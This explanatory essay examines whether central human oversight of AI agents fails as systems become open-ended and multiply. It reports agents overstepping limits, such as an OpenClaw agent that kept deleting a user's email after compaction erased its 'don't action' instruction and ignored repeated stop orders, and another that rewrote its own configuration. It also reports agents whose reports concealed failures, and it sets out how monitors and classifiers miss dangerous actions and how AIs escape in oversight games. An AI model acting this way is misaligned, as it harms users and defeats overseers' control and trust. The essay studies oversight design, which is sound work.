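# Does centralised human oversight of AI become brittle as environments open up and feedback loops multiply?

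## What centralised human oversight is and what is said to break it

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people watch what AI systems do, judge it, and correct or stop the systems when something goes wrong. It is centralised when one person, team or body receives the reports, makes the judgements and holds the power to intervene. Many plans for safe AI depend on centralised oversight. Critics argue that it is brittle, working while AI systems do familiar things at a manageable pace but failing abruptly once the systems keep producing new behaviour and their outputs feed back into what they learn and do next.

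The dispute has sharpened with the spread of AI agents, systems that pursue a goal over many steps by using tools such as a web browser, a payment system or a code editor. A person can read a chatbot's answer, but an agent may take hundreds of actions before anyone sees a result. Human checking is still the normal safeguard. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of where errors enter long agent tasks, cites a survey by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems in 26 fields, which found that 68% ran at most ten steps before an intervention and 74% relied mainly on human evaluation.

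### From signal to intervention

The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS) defines human oversight in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors a system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. These activities happen in sequence. Suppose an agent issues refunds for a shop. The overseer, the person with the duty and power to correct the agent, first receives a signal, which may be a line in a log, a customer's complaint or a flag from a monitor. A monitor is a tool, often itself an AI model, that inspects the agent's actions or reasoning. The overseer then compares the refund with what the agent should have done, and finally reverses the refund, changes the agent's instructions or switches the agent off.

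Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, suggest a rough measure that multiplies the rates of coverage, detection and remediation, so a low rate at any step limits the result. If overseers see 80% of the agent's errors, recognise half of those and repair half of what they recognise, they fix 20% of all errors. Even perfect repair would raise the figure only to 40%. Manheim and Homewood treat detection as the indispensable step. They argue that a second review can catch what a tired reviewer missed, but that further review does not help when reviewers lack the understanding to recognise that kind of failure.

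They also separate oversight from control, although policy documents often use the words interchangeably. Control is applied before or during operation to prevent failures. Examples are a hard cap on the size of a refund and the automatic regulation of a fuel injector, which runs too fast for any human to supervise. Oversight works at the level of policy and management, or after the event, through audits, incident reports, appeals and liability. Its purpose is to find and repair failures and give firms reasons to avoid more. Some oversight is meant to prevent harm, such as an alarm that alerts a person to an anomaly, but it does so only if that person has a control to use. A board that reads incident reports every month may therefore oversee a system well without controlling it. Defenders and critics of centralised human oversight usually use the term to cover both functions, since the same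 body reads the reports and can halt the system.

Human oversight also varies in when a person steps in. A human in the loop approves each action before it happens. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked the user by default before it ran a command or changed a file, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes. A human on the loop watches the system run and interrupts when something looks wrong, as a pilot does with an autopilot. People move between the two. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* summarises an Anthropic study in which experienced users approved fewer individual steps and interrupted more often.

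The errors a human overseer is likely to miss depend on where in the process they step in. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of agents in digital and physical settings, points out that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong detail in one of its steps, while an operator who sees every step may miss the one that matters among hundreds. Knowing that there is a human in the loop is therefore of little use without knowing what that human sees and when.

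### Three senses of "centralised"

Information is centralised when reports on all the systems go to one place. Decision-making is centralised when one body settles what counts as a fault and what to do about it. Stopping power is centralised when only that body can halt a system. A railway can centralise information without centralising stopping power, since one control room follows every train but any passenger can pull the emergency handle.

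In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the EDPS recounts that the group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied, so the decision stayed with Ofqual.

A single overseer can also have the authority to stop an AI agent but no working means of doing so. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) describes a user whose OpenClaw agent began deleting the user's email inbox. The user had told the agent to confirm before acting, but when the agent's working memory filled up, the software compressed it and dropped that instruction. The user could not halt the agent remotely.

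The alternative to central oversight is distributed oversight, in which many agents, people or institutions check one another and no single body sees or decides everything. Since the three senses can vary separately, most real arrangements are centralised in some senses and distributed in others, and an objection to one kind of centralisation may not apply to the others. For example, a body that cannot read every report may still be the right one to control the off switch.

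### Open-ended, looping, drifting, brittle

An open-ended system keeps producing behaviour or results that an observer could not have predicted from its past behaviour. Popular music is an everyday example. A listener who knew every record released by 1970 could not have predicted hip-hop, but could learn to follow it by listening. Sheth and colleagues adopt a definition that requires results to be both novel and learnable (the next section gives the formal version). Television static does not qualify because an observer can never learn to follow it. Sheth and colleagues say that fully open-ended AI systems are not yet in wide use, and that today's agents with lasting memory are partly open-ended. An overseer's approval of an open-ended system can go out of date, because results that looked safe at one time may not represent what the system produces later.

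A feedback loop is a circuit in which a system's outputs change its later inputs, its training or its surroundings. Some loops amplify, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and the sound grows into a howl, while others stabilise, as when a thermostat holds a room at a steady temperature. Critics of central oversight worry about loops that hide their own errors, and Manheim and Homewood cite predictive policing as an example. Software sends officers to a district, the officers record more crime because they are there, and the new records seem to confirm the forecast. An overseer who checks the forecasts against the records finds that they agree. The loop is closed if no correcting information enters from outside.

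Overseers can become part of a feedback loop. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) warn that because developers commonly train models on human feedback, training could reinforce the effects of poor oversight. A careless approval might then do damage when the action goes ahead and again when a later model learns from it. They present this loop as a possibility, so it still needs to be tested.

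Objective drift occurs when what a system in effect pursues gradually moves away from what its overseers intended. This can happen without anyone deciding on it, and noticing it requires knowing the original aim. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* treats drift as divergence from an explicit reference, such as a stated goal, plan or policy. In another OpenClaw incident that Sheth and colleagues report, an agent scheduled a nightly job that added new behavioural instructions to its own configuration file. Two weeks passed before anyone noticed the change in its behaviour. The inbox deletion was a different kind of failure, because the agent lost an instruction all at once.

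Something is brittle if it works well within the range it was designed for but fails abruptly, or without warning, outside it. A dry twig, for example, bears weight with no visible strain until it snaps. The EDPS gives the technical example of a fatal crash in 2016, when a Tesla on autopilot did not detect a white truck crossing the road against a bright sky.

Oversight is brittle if it has a good record right up to the limit of what it can handle, and that record gives little hint of where the limit is. This is a much stronger claim than that oversight is imperfect. An overseer who misses one error in twenty, whatever the workload, is imperfect, but a firm can plan for that with a second check or a reserve against losses. A firm can also manage oversight that slowly worsens as work piles up, because it can see the decline. Even plentiful evidence that reviewers make mistakes therefore cannot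 show that oversight is brittle. Critics need evidence of a steep drop in performance, or of failures that the usual signals do not reveal.

### What EU law requires

The best-known legal rule on the subject is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. It applies to "high-risk" systems, a class that includes AI used in recruitment, education and credit assessment, and its demands fall mainly on the design of the system. Providers, the companies that put such systems on the market, must build them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people assigned to this task must be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

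- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

The article lists monitoring, overriding and stopping as separate abilities and does not require one person or team to hold them all. For remote biometric identification, the law divides the decision by requiring two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

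None of this applies yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but that summer the EU amended the Act. The amending regulation, as adopted by the Council of the EU (2026), moves the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for those covered by EU product-safety law. It cites the late arrival of technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities as reasons for the delay. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the change took effect on 27 July 2026.

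Legal scholars doubt that the rule suits agents. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the Act tacitly assumes systems with clear boundaries, stable risks and well-defined human roles, and that these premises "become brittle" when an agent acts and adapts by itself. They add that many agents will not count as high-risk, so Article 14 would not apply to them. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways that cannot be traced cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. Both papers find a mismatch between the law and the technology, which does not show that human overseers fail in practice.

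### A firm with five reviewers

An invented firm makes the arguments easier to compare. It runs about 200 agents, which answer customers, pay invoices and change its software. A monitor inspects their actions and flags any that look wrong. All flags go into one queue, which is handled by five reviewers. For each flag, a reviewer reads the agent's log, then dismisses the flag, corrects the agent or stops it. Nobody else in the firm may overrule or stop an agent.

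The firm is centralised in all three senses. It also depends heavily on the monitor, because the reviewers look only at flagged actions. On an ordinary day, most of these are harmless. The agents keep notes from one task to the next, and the firm uses the reviewers' rulings to train later versions of both the agents and the monitor, so a mistaken ruling can affect later cases.

### The parts of the claim

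"Central oversight becomes brittle" combines several claims, each of which could be true or false independently. One is about capacity, meaning whether five people can handle the number and variety of problems that 200 agents create, and what happens when they cannot. The load depends on more than how good the agents are. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a test, READY, of two systems whose accuracy when working alone differed by 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. A later section works out how the firm's queue behaves as flags arrive faster.

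Even reviewers with enough time may stop looking closely. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. This may not reflect inattention, because most of those prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, but a reviewer who approves almost everything gets little practice at rejecting requests. Mitchell and colleagues make the stronger claim that long use of automated systems weakens the skills that oversight needs.

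According to the drift argument, feedback loops move a system's objectives, and perhaps the overseers' own standards, so slowly that no single step looks wrong. This argument depends on whether correction from outside the loop can hold them in place. Oversight also depends on reliable signals, because even alert reviewers with enough time can judge only what reaches them. Mitchell and colleagues point to agents whose stated reasoning did not reflect what drove their actions, and to others whose reports concealed failures.

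If central oversight fails under some condition, that favours another arrangement only if the alternative does better under the same condition. For example, five separate teams with one reviewer each might review the flags no faster, and might miss a pattern that shows only across teams.

There are three proposed responses. The first keeps final authority with a central group of people and gives them machine monitors so they can oversee more. The second spreads the checking, and sometimes the power to stop a system, across many agents and institutions. The third tries to reduce the need for oversight, either by building values into the systems or by confining them to environments where mistakes can do little harm. These responses can be combined in practice. The five-reviewer firm already uses a monitor, and it could also cap its agents' payments immediately without hiring anyone.

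## The case that central oversight fails in open-ended settings

Critics of central oversight make two main arguments. The first is that an overseer approves a system based on what it has done so far, but an open-ended system goes on to do things it hasn't done before. The second is that the ways AI agents can affect one another multiply faster than any organisation can hire people to watch them.

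### How an approval goes out of date

Sheth and colleagues take their definition of an open-ended system from Hughes and colleagues, who framed it in 2024 around an observer trying to predict what the system will produce. Suppose the observer studies every output up to date t and then stops learning. Write L(t, t′) for the observer's expected error in predicting the output of a later date t′. An open-ended system meets two conditions:

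- Novelty: for any t and t′, there is a still later date t″ whose output is harder to predict, so L(t, t″) > L(t, t′).
- Learnability: an observer who goes on watching until t′ predicts the output of t″ better than one who stopped at t, so L(t′, t″) < L(t, t″).

In the hypothetical firm with five reviewers and 200 agents, a reviewer who studied the agents only in March would find their behaviour increasingly hard to predict. A colleague who kept reading the logs until August would be better at predicting what the agents did in September.

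Prediction error is not the same as danger, so Sheth and colleagues add a measure of harm. R(t, t′) is the harm that an observer with the knowledge of date t expects from the output of date t′, and ε is the most harm the overseers will accept. A safety certificate fails if there are dates t < t′ < t″ for which

R(t, t′) ≤ ε and R(t, t″) > ε.

Suppose the firm will accept an expected loss of £1,000 a week from its refund agent. On 1 March the reviewers put the chance of a £50,000 batch of wrong refunds in the first week of April at 1%. The expected loss is £500, so they approve the agent. By the first week of September the agent will be working from six months of its own notes, so they would put the chance for that week at 4%. The expected loss would then be £2,000, twice the limit, but an approval without an end date would still be in force.

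Both figures date from March. Reviewers who had worked out the second one could have limited the approval to the spring, so the formula describes a manageable fault, a certificate that runs too long. It leaves out a worse case, in which the reviewers also estimate the September loss at £500 because nobody has thought of the behaviour that will cause it.

The definition also does not establish how often certificates will fail. L measures surprise and R measures harm, and a program that composed new melodies forever could keep raising L without changing R. Sheth and colleagues likewise note that novelty and learnability alone do not imply a parallel condition for human values. Surprise may also level off. An error that rises from 1 to 1.5 to 1.75, with each step half the size of the last, satisfies the novelty condition but never reaches 2. The definition does establish that a one-off approval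 can expire, and that an overseer who keeps learning will predict better than one who has stopped.

### Why keeping up is hard

Sheth and colleagues then list the difficulties facing anyone who tries to keep learning, starting with unpredictability. A conventional learning system pursues a fixed reward, so an overseer can at least expect behaviour that scores well. An open-ended system has no fixed reward, and some methods reward it for departing from what it did before. A system that makes scientific discoveries may produce a harmless one or one that helps someone make a dangerous biological agent, and nobody can tell at the outset which it will be.

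Open-ended search is also harder to control. Because it has no fixed target, it can find solutions that nobody would have thought to ask for, but nobody can easily steer it towards safe ones. Rules also become outdated as the system acquires skills and its surroundings change. For example, a cap on the size of a single refund stops working once the agent learns to split one refund into several.

Values are even harder to check. Alignment research usually compares a system's behaviour with a written objective. In an open-ended system, the process itself favours some results over others, and its designers may have built in the wrong preference. The system may also acquire drives of its own. Sheth and colleagues compare this with evolution, which selected for reproductive success and produced humans who crave sugar. Approval of a system's values can therefore go out of date, as a safety certificate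 can, for instance when an agent rewrites its own instructions. Agents that each behave well can also cause harm together, which an overseer who examines them one at a time will miss.

Poor traceability makes it hard to learn from a failure. Small early differences grow large, so rerunning the system may not reproduce the fault. The overseer also learns little from changing one factor, because the change affects everything that follows. An overseer who cannot find the cause may be able to undo the damage but cannot tell which other agents have the same fault.

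Sheth and colleagues support these points mainly with reasoning and examples, and most of them apply to any overseer. A local team would find a creative agent just as hard to predict. A central body may even have an advantage in traceability, since it holds all the logs.

### The deleted emails

Their main example of unpredictability is the OpenClaw agent that deleted a user's email. They cite a newspaper report, but the first account came from the user, Summer Yue, who directs research on alignment and safety at Meta. Willison (2026), a programmer, reproduced Yue's posts of 23 February and a screenshot of the exchange on his blog.

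Yue had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete in an inbox, adding "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked well on a small test inbox. The real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, the summarising step that dropped the instruction. The screenshot shows Yue asking at 6:00 pm what the agent was doing, then telling it to stop three times in three minutes. The agent kept issuing commands, including one to delete everything older than 15 February that was not on its list of mail to keep, and Yue had to run to the computer to stop it.

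A later account slightly exaggerated the incident. Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, quotes the researcher Kate Crawford telling a trade fair that the agent had deleted the entire inbox, but the commands in the screenshot targeted older mail. Ahmed also reports that Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake".

This was brittle behaviour in the strict sense, because the agent had a good record on the small inbox and then failed suddenly, without warning, on the large one. It is less clear that open-endedness caused the failure, since the agent did nothing inventive and the fault was easy to reproduce.

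Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, ran 100 sessions in which an agent received the same kind of task and the same instruction to wait. Before compaction, the agent deleted nothing without permission. After compaction, when a scripted message told it to continue, it made unauthorised deletions in 30 sessions. The compaction summary kept the instruction in only 25 sessions. Unauthorised deletions occurred in 2 of those (8%), compared with 28 of the 75 sessions that lost the instruction (37%). When the user repeated the instruction after compaction, the total fell from 30 sessions to 13.

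Compaction seems especially likely to remove the instructions that overseers depend on. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined real sessions between users and agents and found that instructions about how to work and what not to do disappeared six times as often as descriptions of what to build. Someone would probably notice if an agent forgot its task, because it would stop or ask for help, but an agent that has forgotten only a restriction still looks competent.

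Much of this fault can be fixed with engineering. Wang and colleagues used a small language model to read the user's messages, keep a separate list of constraints and add it to each summary. The list retained over 90% of the constraints. When asked to choose between a compliant and a non-compliant answer, models chose correctly 93% to 96% of the time, compared with about 54% after ordinary compaction, little better than guessing. But a two-way choice is easier than running a real inbox, and even a few failures in every hundred are too many if a deletion cannot be undone.

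The incident involved one user and one agent, so it cannot show that a central body does worse than several local ones. A committee of ten would also have lost its instruction if the only copy had been in the conversation. The more practical lesson is to keep the rule, and the means of stopping the agent, where the agent's memory cannot affect them.

### More agents, many more pairs

Andy Williams makes the argument from numbers most plainly in *Why Linear AI Safety Hits a Wall*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Williams argues that each extra auditor or rule adds a fixed amount of coverage, while each new agent can interact with all the agents already there. In *Can Alignment Scale Faster Than Misalignment?*, a comment on the same forum, Williams concludes that central oversight becomes "structurally incapable of keeping pace".

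A group of n agents contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. If an organisation employs one overseer for every ten agents, the numbers grow as follows:

| Agents | Pairs | Overseers | Pairs per overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 1 | 45 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 10 | 495 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 100 | 4,995 |

If the numbers of agents and overseers both grow tenfold, each overseer still has about ten times as many pairs of agents to oversee. Williams makes the stronger claim that each new agent can bring "exponentially more interactions". This is right if interactions include groups of any size, since ten agents form 1,013 groups of two or more and an eleventh agent roughly doubles that. It is wrong for pairs alone, which grow roughly with the square of the number of agents.

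Even so, on this arithmetic oversight would decline gradually and predictably. If each overseer can check 100 pairs, coverage falls from every pair among ten agents to 20% of pairs among 100 and 2% among 1,000. Williams predicts sudden "phase transitions" beyond conventional control, but doesn't say at how many agents one would happen.

Many of those pairs may also have nothing to do with each other. Moltbook, a forum launched in January 2026 where AI agents post and humans are only supposed to watch, gives some idea of how agents interact when left to themselves. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) studied its first twelve days and found that, among 14,067 agents, only 0.055% of the possible links from a commenter to the author of a post occurred. That is an undercount, because Moltbook released at most 100 comments per post. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*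 (2026) counted replies among 5,981 agents and found 0.2% of the possible links, with the median agent replying to only one other.

Activity was also concentrated in a few agents. In *MoltGraph* (2026), a record of 30 days on the site, the top 1% of agents accounted for 29% of engagement and about 46% of brokerage, a measure of how often an agent lies on the shortest route between two others. That 1% was about 119 accounts, few enough for a small team to follow.

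However, watching only the busiest accounts would leave gaps. When Price and colleagues set aside the largest discussion areas, they found 804 agents in 99 small communities that were not visible in the network as a whole. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* also reports that, although direct replies were rare, chains of replies averaging about three steps connected most agents, so a harmful instruction could spread far in a few steps.

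The count also depends on what qualifies as an interaction. Among the 10,191 agents who wrote posts on Moltbook, about 62% of pairs had posted in the same area, and counting those pairs makes the network look dense again. The firm's agents may likewise edit the same software or spend from the same bank account without ever exchanging a message. But an overseer can monitor a shared resource. A reviewer who follows the bank account can see every payment without examining any of the 19,900 pairs formed by the firm's 200 agents. Moltbook is also an imperfect guide, because weak verification meant that some of its "agents" may have been people.

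Readers on LessWrong had a more basic objection. One commenter on *Why Linear AI Safety Hits a Wall* agreed that AI systems are complex and chaotic but said the post read like marketing, and asked for the mathematics. The same reader then posted a critique written by Anthropic's model Claude. According to the critique, Williams had specified neither a growth rate nor a bottleneck, and had given no testable definition of "decentralised collective intelligence", the network of people and AI systems that Williams wants to replace central control with. Williams offered to send an algorithm and case studies privately, and replied that insisting on mathematics might shut out valuable insights. That may be true in general, but a claim that one quantity outgrows another is mathematical and requires both growth rates.

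The omission especially weakens the case for the alternative. Williams treats links between AI agents as a danger and links between members of a decentralised network as a strength, although the same formula gives the number of both. A thousand overseers who had to reconcile their findings with one another would have 499,500 channels to maintain.

Williams also addresses brittleness more directly, arguing that a centralised system has no backup if its few central bodies fail. *Intelligence Sequencing and the Path-Dependence of Intelligence Evolution* (2025) develops this into an argument for spreading intelligence across many partly independent nodes, so that no single failure can bring down the whole system. The firm has this weakness because a mistaken belief shared by its five reviewers would affect all 200 agents. But many nodes are safer only if they fail independently, which is doubtful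 if most of them run the same model.

### Does the need to adapt rule out a central overseer?

Neither argument fully supports its conclusion. Together they give good reason to think that oversight of an open-ended system must keep changing. To show that central oversight must fail, a critic also has to show that a central body cannot change fast enough.

Sheth and colleagues do not claim this. They write that humans ultimately define what is safe, and they treat human involvement as central to oversight. "Central" here means indispensable, and the humans could sit in one body or many. They accept that people alone cannot cope with the volume. FunSearch, a program that discovered a new method of packing items into bins, needed about a million iterations to reach a useful result. They propose a hierarchy in which lightweight monitors screen everything and pass doubtful cases up to more capable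 supervisors, much as the firm's monitor feeds its queue. They also reject the hope that groups of agents will regulate themselves, because coordination observed in controlled settings may not last in open-ended ones.

Whether a central body can adapt in time depends largely on how fast it can review agents compared with how fast its approvals go out of date. Suppose each agent takes one reviewer two working days to re-review, so that the five reviewers need 80 working days to cover all 200. If an approval stays sound for 100 working days, the firm keeps up. If it stays sound for 40, each agent spends half its time on an outdated approval, and if it stays sound for only 20, each spends three-quarters. Splitting the reviewers into five independent teams changes none of these figures unless specialists work faster. Monitors that cut a review to half a day would shorten the full round to 20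 working days, which is fast enough in all three cases.

The firm could also slow the agents down. Sheth and colleagues suggest budgets that limit how much a system may change from one output to the next, and they argue that no open-ended system can maximise speed, novelty and safety together. They illustrate the trade-off with OpenClaw, which reportedly passed 300,000 users within 60 days while an audit found 512 vulnerabilities in its registry of add-on skills. If they are right, a central body that can slow its systems down can always gain time, but the systems will be slower and less inventive. Central oversight fails when nobody will accept that loss or, as Yue discovered, when the controls for slowing the system don't work.

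Williams's objection that human values are "under active construction" counts against giving an AI system a fixed list of rules, but a central body can revise its rules, as legislatures do. A stricter argument would need to show that the body lacks enough different responses no matter how often it revises them. A later section discusses Ashby's principle of requisite variety, which addresses this problem.

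Sheth and colleagues suggest adaptive oversight, in which specialised oversight systems could evolve alongside the systems they monitor and might be open-ended themselves. The certification condition would then apply to the overseer too, since a monitor that was safe to rely on in March might not be by September. Someone would have to keep re-approving it, which would give the firm's five reviewers one more changing system to follow.

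## The case for central human authority supported by machine monitors

Defenders of central oversight accept that five people cannot read everything 200 agents do. They argue that machines should check each action, while people decide what the agents may do, rule on cases the machines cannot settle and keep the power to stop everything.

The behaviour of Claude Code's users gives this division of labour some support. They approve nearly every request to run a single command, but Anthropic reports that they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work. The gap shows that people who approve commands almost automatically will still object to a proposed course of action, though it does not prove that they judge plans better, because a plan leaves more room for disagreement than a routine command. Many users have also stopped approving commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions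 start in a mode that skips the prompts.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Auto mode hands the approval of single actions to a second AI model, the classifier. Anthropic made it the default for individual and team plans in August 2026. Anthropic's documentation sets out what happens each time the agent tries to run a command, change a file or contact another service:

1. Claude Code applies any matching rule that the user or the organisation has written. The rule may allow the action, block it or require the user's approval.
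2. If no rule settles the matter, Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit those in the project folder, with a few exceptions.
3. Almost everything else goes to the classifier.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way to do the task.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's actions, apart from simple look-ups. Anthropic withheld the agent's explanations so that the agent could not use them to cause a bad decision, and withheld the contents of files and web pages so that malicious instructions on a web page could not reach the classifier. A separate probe scans those contents and warns the agent about anything suspicious.

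One drawback of this approach is that if the agent tries to cancel job "abc123", the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked up the ID or made it up. Anthropic also tried showing the classifier only the agent's actions. That version missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked some that the user had plainly asked for.

By default, the classifier blocks actions that are destructive, hard to undo or directed outside the project, such as sending sensitive data to an outside service, deleting cloud storage in bulk or merging code that no human has approved. Some rules protect the oversight itself. For example, the agent may not alter its session records or send keystrokes to Claude Code's own controls.

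Users can lift many blocks by asking for the exact action. For example, "force-push this branch" authorises a force-push, which can overwrite shared work, but "clean up the repo" does not. No request can lift the ban on sending private data outside while auto mode is on. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, administrators can add rules for a whole organisation that developers cannot remove. Developers' own exceptions can still override the softer of these rules, so for anything that must never happen, the guide recommends deny rules, which apply before the classifier is involved.

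Deny rules also guard against the fault behind the deleted emails, because they are stored in a settings file that compaction does not affect. If a user writes "don't push" in the conversation instead, the classifier blocks pushes until the user lifts the ban. But it rereads the conversation at each check, so compaction can still erase the instruction.

After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If the classifier gives no verdict, the action does not run. Unattended runs usually have nobody to ask. Claude Code originally ended these runs when they reached either limit, but it now refuses the action and lets the agent continue, so no human handles the exception.

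People can cope with the exceptions only if there are few enough of them. In the version Anthropic described at launch, a fast filter gave a yes-or-no answer on each action, and a slower check reasoned about the ones it flagged. On 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, the filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5%, while the two stages together wrongly blocked 0.4%. Suppose the firm's agents send 20,000 actions a day to such a classifier, and every block goes to the five reviewers. Each reviewer would get about 340 false alarms a day from the filter alone, and 16 from the full system.

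The slower check also raised the miss rate, from 6.6% to 17% on 52 dangerous actions from real sessions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic has since given the classifier more context, which cut the miss rate from 12% to 7% on attacks designed by the firm Apollo Research. Those attacks were synthetic, so the 7% is not comparable with the earlier 17%. The classifier blocked far more dangerous commands than paid testers did, in a comparison that a later section examines.

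Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a harsher result second-hand, from an outside test on 128 ambiguous tasks that found a miss rate of 81%. Many of the risky changes were edits to project files, which never reach the classifier. The test predates the improvements Anthropic announced in August. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

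Auto mode is only partly centralised. Anthropic and an organisation's administrators write the general rules, but exceptions go to the person who set the task. In the firm, exceptions would go to five reviewers who had not set the task and would know less about what the user had agreed to. Misjudged consent caused most of the misses, so a firm that moved exceptions to a central desk would need to send the original request with each one.

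### Oversight in layers

A check on single actions cannot reveal a fault that appears only across thousands of them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) therefore places at least three layers of oversight around a task, each with its own people and timescale. In one example, a hospital uses AI to detect bleeding in head scans. A radiologist corrects a wrong report on one patient in real time. In the systemic layer, a safety officer or developer looks for patterns over days or weeks and may have the system retrained. In the compliance layer, an officer enforces the hospital's legal and contractual duties.

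In every layer, people monitor the system, assess the risk, decide and intervene. They can also pass a problem to another layer. For example, a radiologist who keeps finding the same error can alert the developers.

Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and tried it on four uses of AI. In the hiring case, they found that two overseers might each leave oversight to the other. The template can therefore find gaps on paper, but they did not measure whether it prevents harm. They also accept that real-time human oversight may be infeasible where many agents interact.

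*The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) applies a model from the British management theorist Stafford Beer to AI agents. In Beer's model, every working unit contains a complete management system in miniature. Under the framework, each department watches and corrects its own agents within limits that the head office sets. Software handles routine deviations, an AI investigator examines doubtful ones, and people make the remaining decisions.

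Bad news can weaken as it moves up a hierarchy, so Beer added an emergency channel, which he called "algedonic", from the Greek words for pain and pleasure. In the CASE version, a severe alert skips every tier and goes straight to the accountable executive. If one of the firm's agents began emptying the bank account, the alarm would reach the executive without waiting behind a disputed refund in the reviewers' queue.

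CASE also tightens limits automatically. Suppose the firm requires 99.9% of 20,000 daily decisions to be sound. That leaves an "error budget" of 20 bad decisions a day, and as the agents use it up, they lose autonomy and more decisions go to people. But undetected errors don't count against the budget, so agents with a poor monitor could keep their autonomy for longer.

Telukunta and colleagues express the whole requirement as an inequality:

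V(human) × G ≥ V(agents).

V(agents) is the variety of behaviour that needs regulating at the busiest time, V(human) is the variety people can handle unaided, and G is the gain from tools such as automatic triage. A later section examines the principle behind the inequality. It implies that a firm that gets better at launching agents can end up with more than it can oversee. If variety grew with the number of pairs of agents, going from 200 agents to 400 would mean that the same five reviewers needed about four times the gain from their tools. Few organisations seem ready for this. Telukunta and colleagues scored 35 public deployments, and all fell into the lowest band of their maturity scale.

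Beer's design also gives departments some power that a central body might want to keep, since they can halt their own agents without relying on the centre. The centre keeps the authority to set limits, which may be the power that most needs to be central.

*Out of Control* (Perrier, 2025) describes an "alignment control stack" of ten layers, running from hardware through training and outputs to groups of agents and society. Each layer has its own measurements and controls. Faults can spread to higher layers, and correcting them often requires changes lower down. If bad training data cause the refund agent's errors, reviewers can keep reversing refunds without removing the cause.

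Perrier wants the controls at each layer to carry a guarantee, such as a maximum error, that the next layer can rely on. The worked example is a toy model in which a simple linear equation relates the AI's internal settings to a safety score. Nobody has such an equation for a large language model, so the stack of layers is more useful for locating a fault than for guaranteeing a repair.

### When the overseer is less capable

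All these designs assume that a monitor or person can recognise a bad action when they see it. This assumption becomes doubtful when the agents are more capable than their overseers. Scalable oversight aims to let weaker judges supervise stronger systems, usually with help from other AI systems.

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how the success of oversight changes as the gap in ability between the overseer and the overseen system grows. They had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to catch or contain a "Houdini". They gave each model Elo ratings, as in chess, where a player rated 400 points below an opponent wins about 9% of the time. They then worked out how a model's skill in each role rises with its general ability.

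They used these results to study nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one, and so on. Smaller steps make each check easier, but every check has to succeed. Suppose a game favours the Guard by 400 points when both players have equal general ability, and skill rises point for point with ability. If the Houdini is 400 points more able, a single check succeeds half the time. Splitting that gap into two equal steps raises the chance that every check succeeds to 58%, but splitting it into three gives only 56%.

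With the best number of steps, Engels and colleagues estimated these success rates for a gap of 400 points in general ability:

| Game | The Guard's task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two AI debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden enemy in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot hidden harmful behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

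Debate looks much safer than the other games, but a judge could be right half the time by tossing a coin. Success rates generally fall further as the capability gap grows, but they fall gradually. By this model, oversight of much stronger systems is therefore poor but not brittle, provided that overseers know how large the gap is. The games are also simplified, the Houdinis were instructed to misbehave, and the calculation treats each check as independent.

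Later experiments show when help from another AI works. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, gave a weaker judge a critic's view of a stronger model's answers to coding and logic problems. The judge's decisions improved in three of five pairings of models, mainly because it accepted fewer wrong answers. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. A single critique gave almost all the benefit, so the firm could attach one independent critique to each flag instead of staging a full debate.

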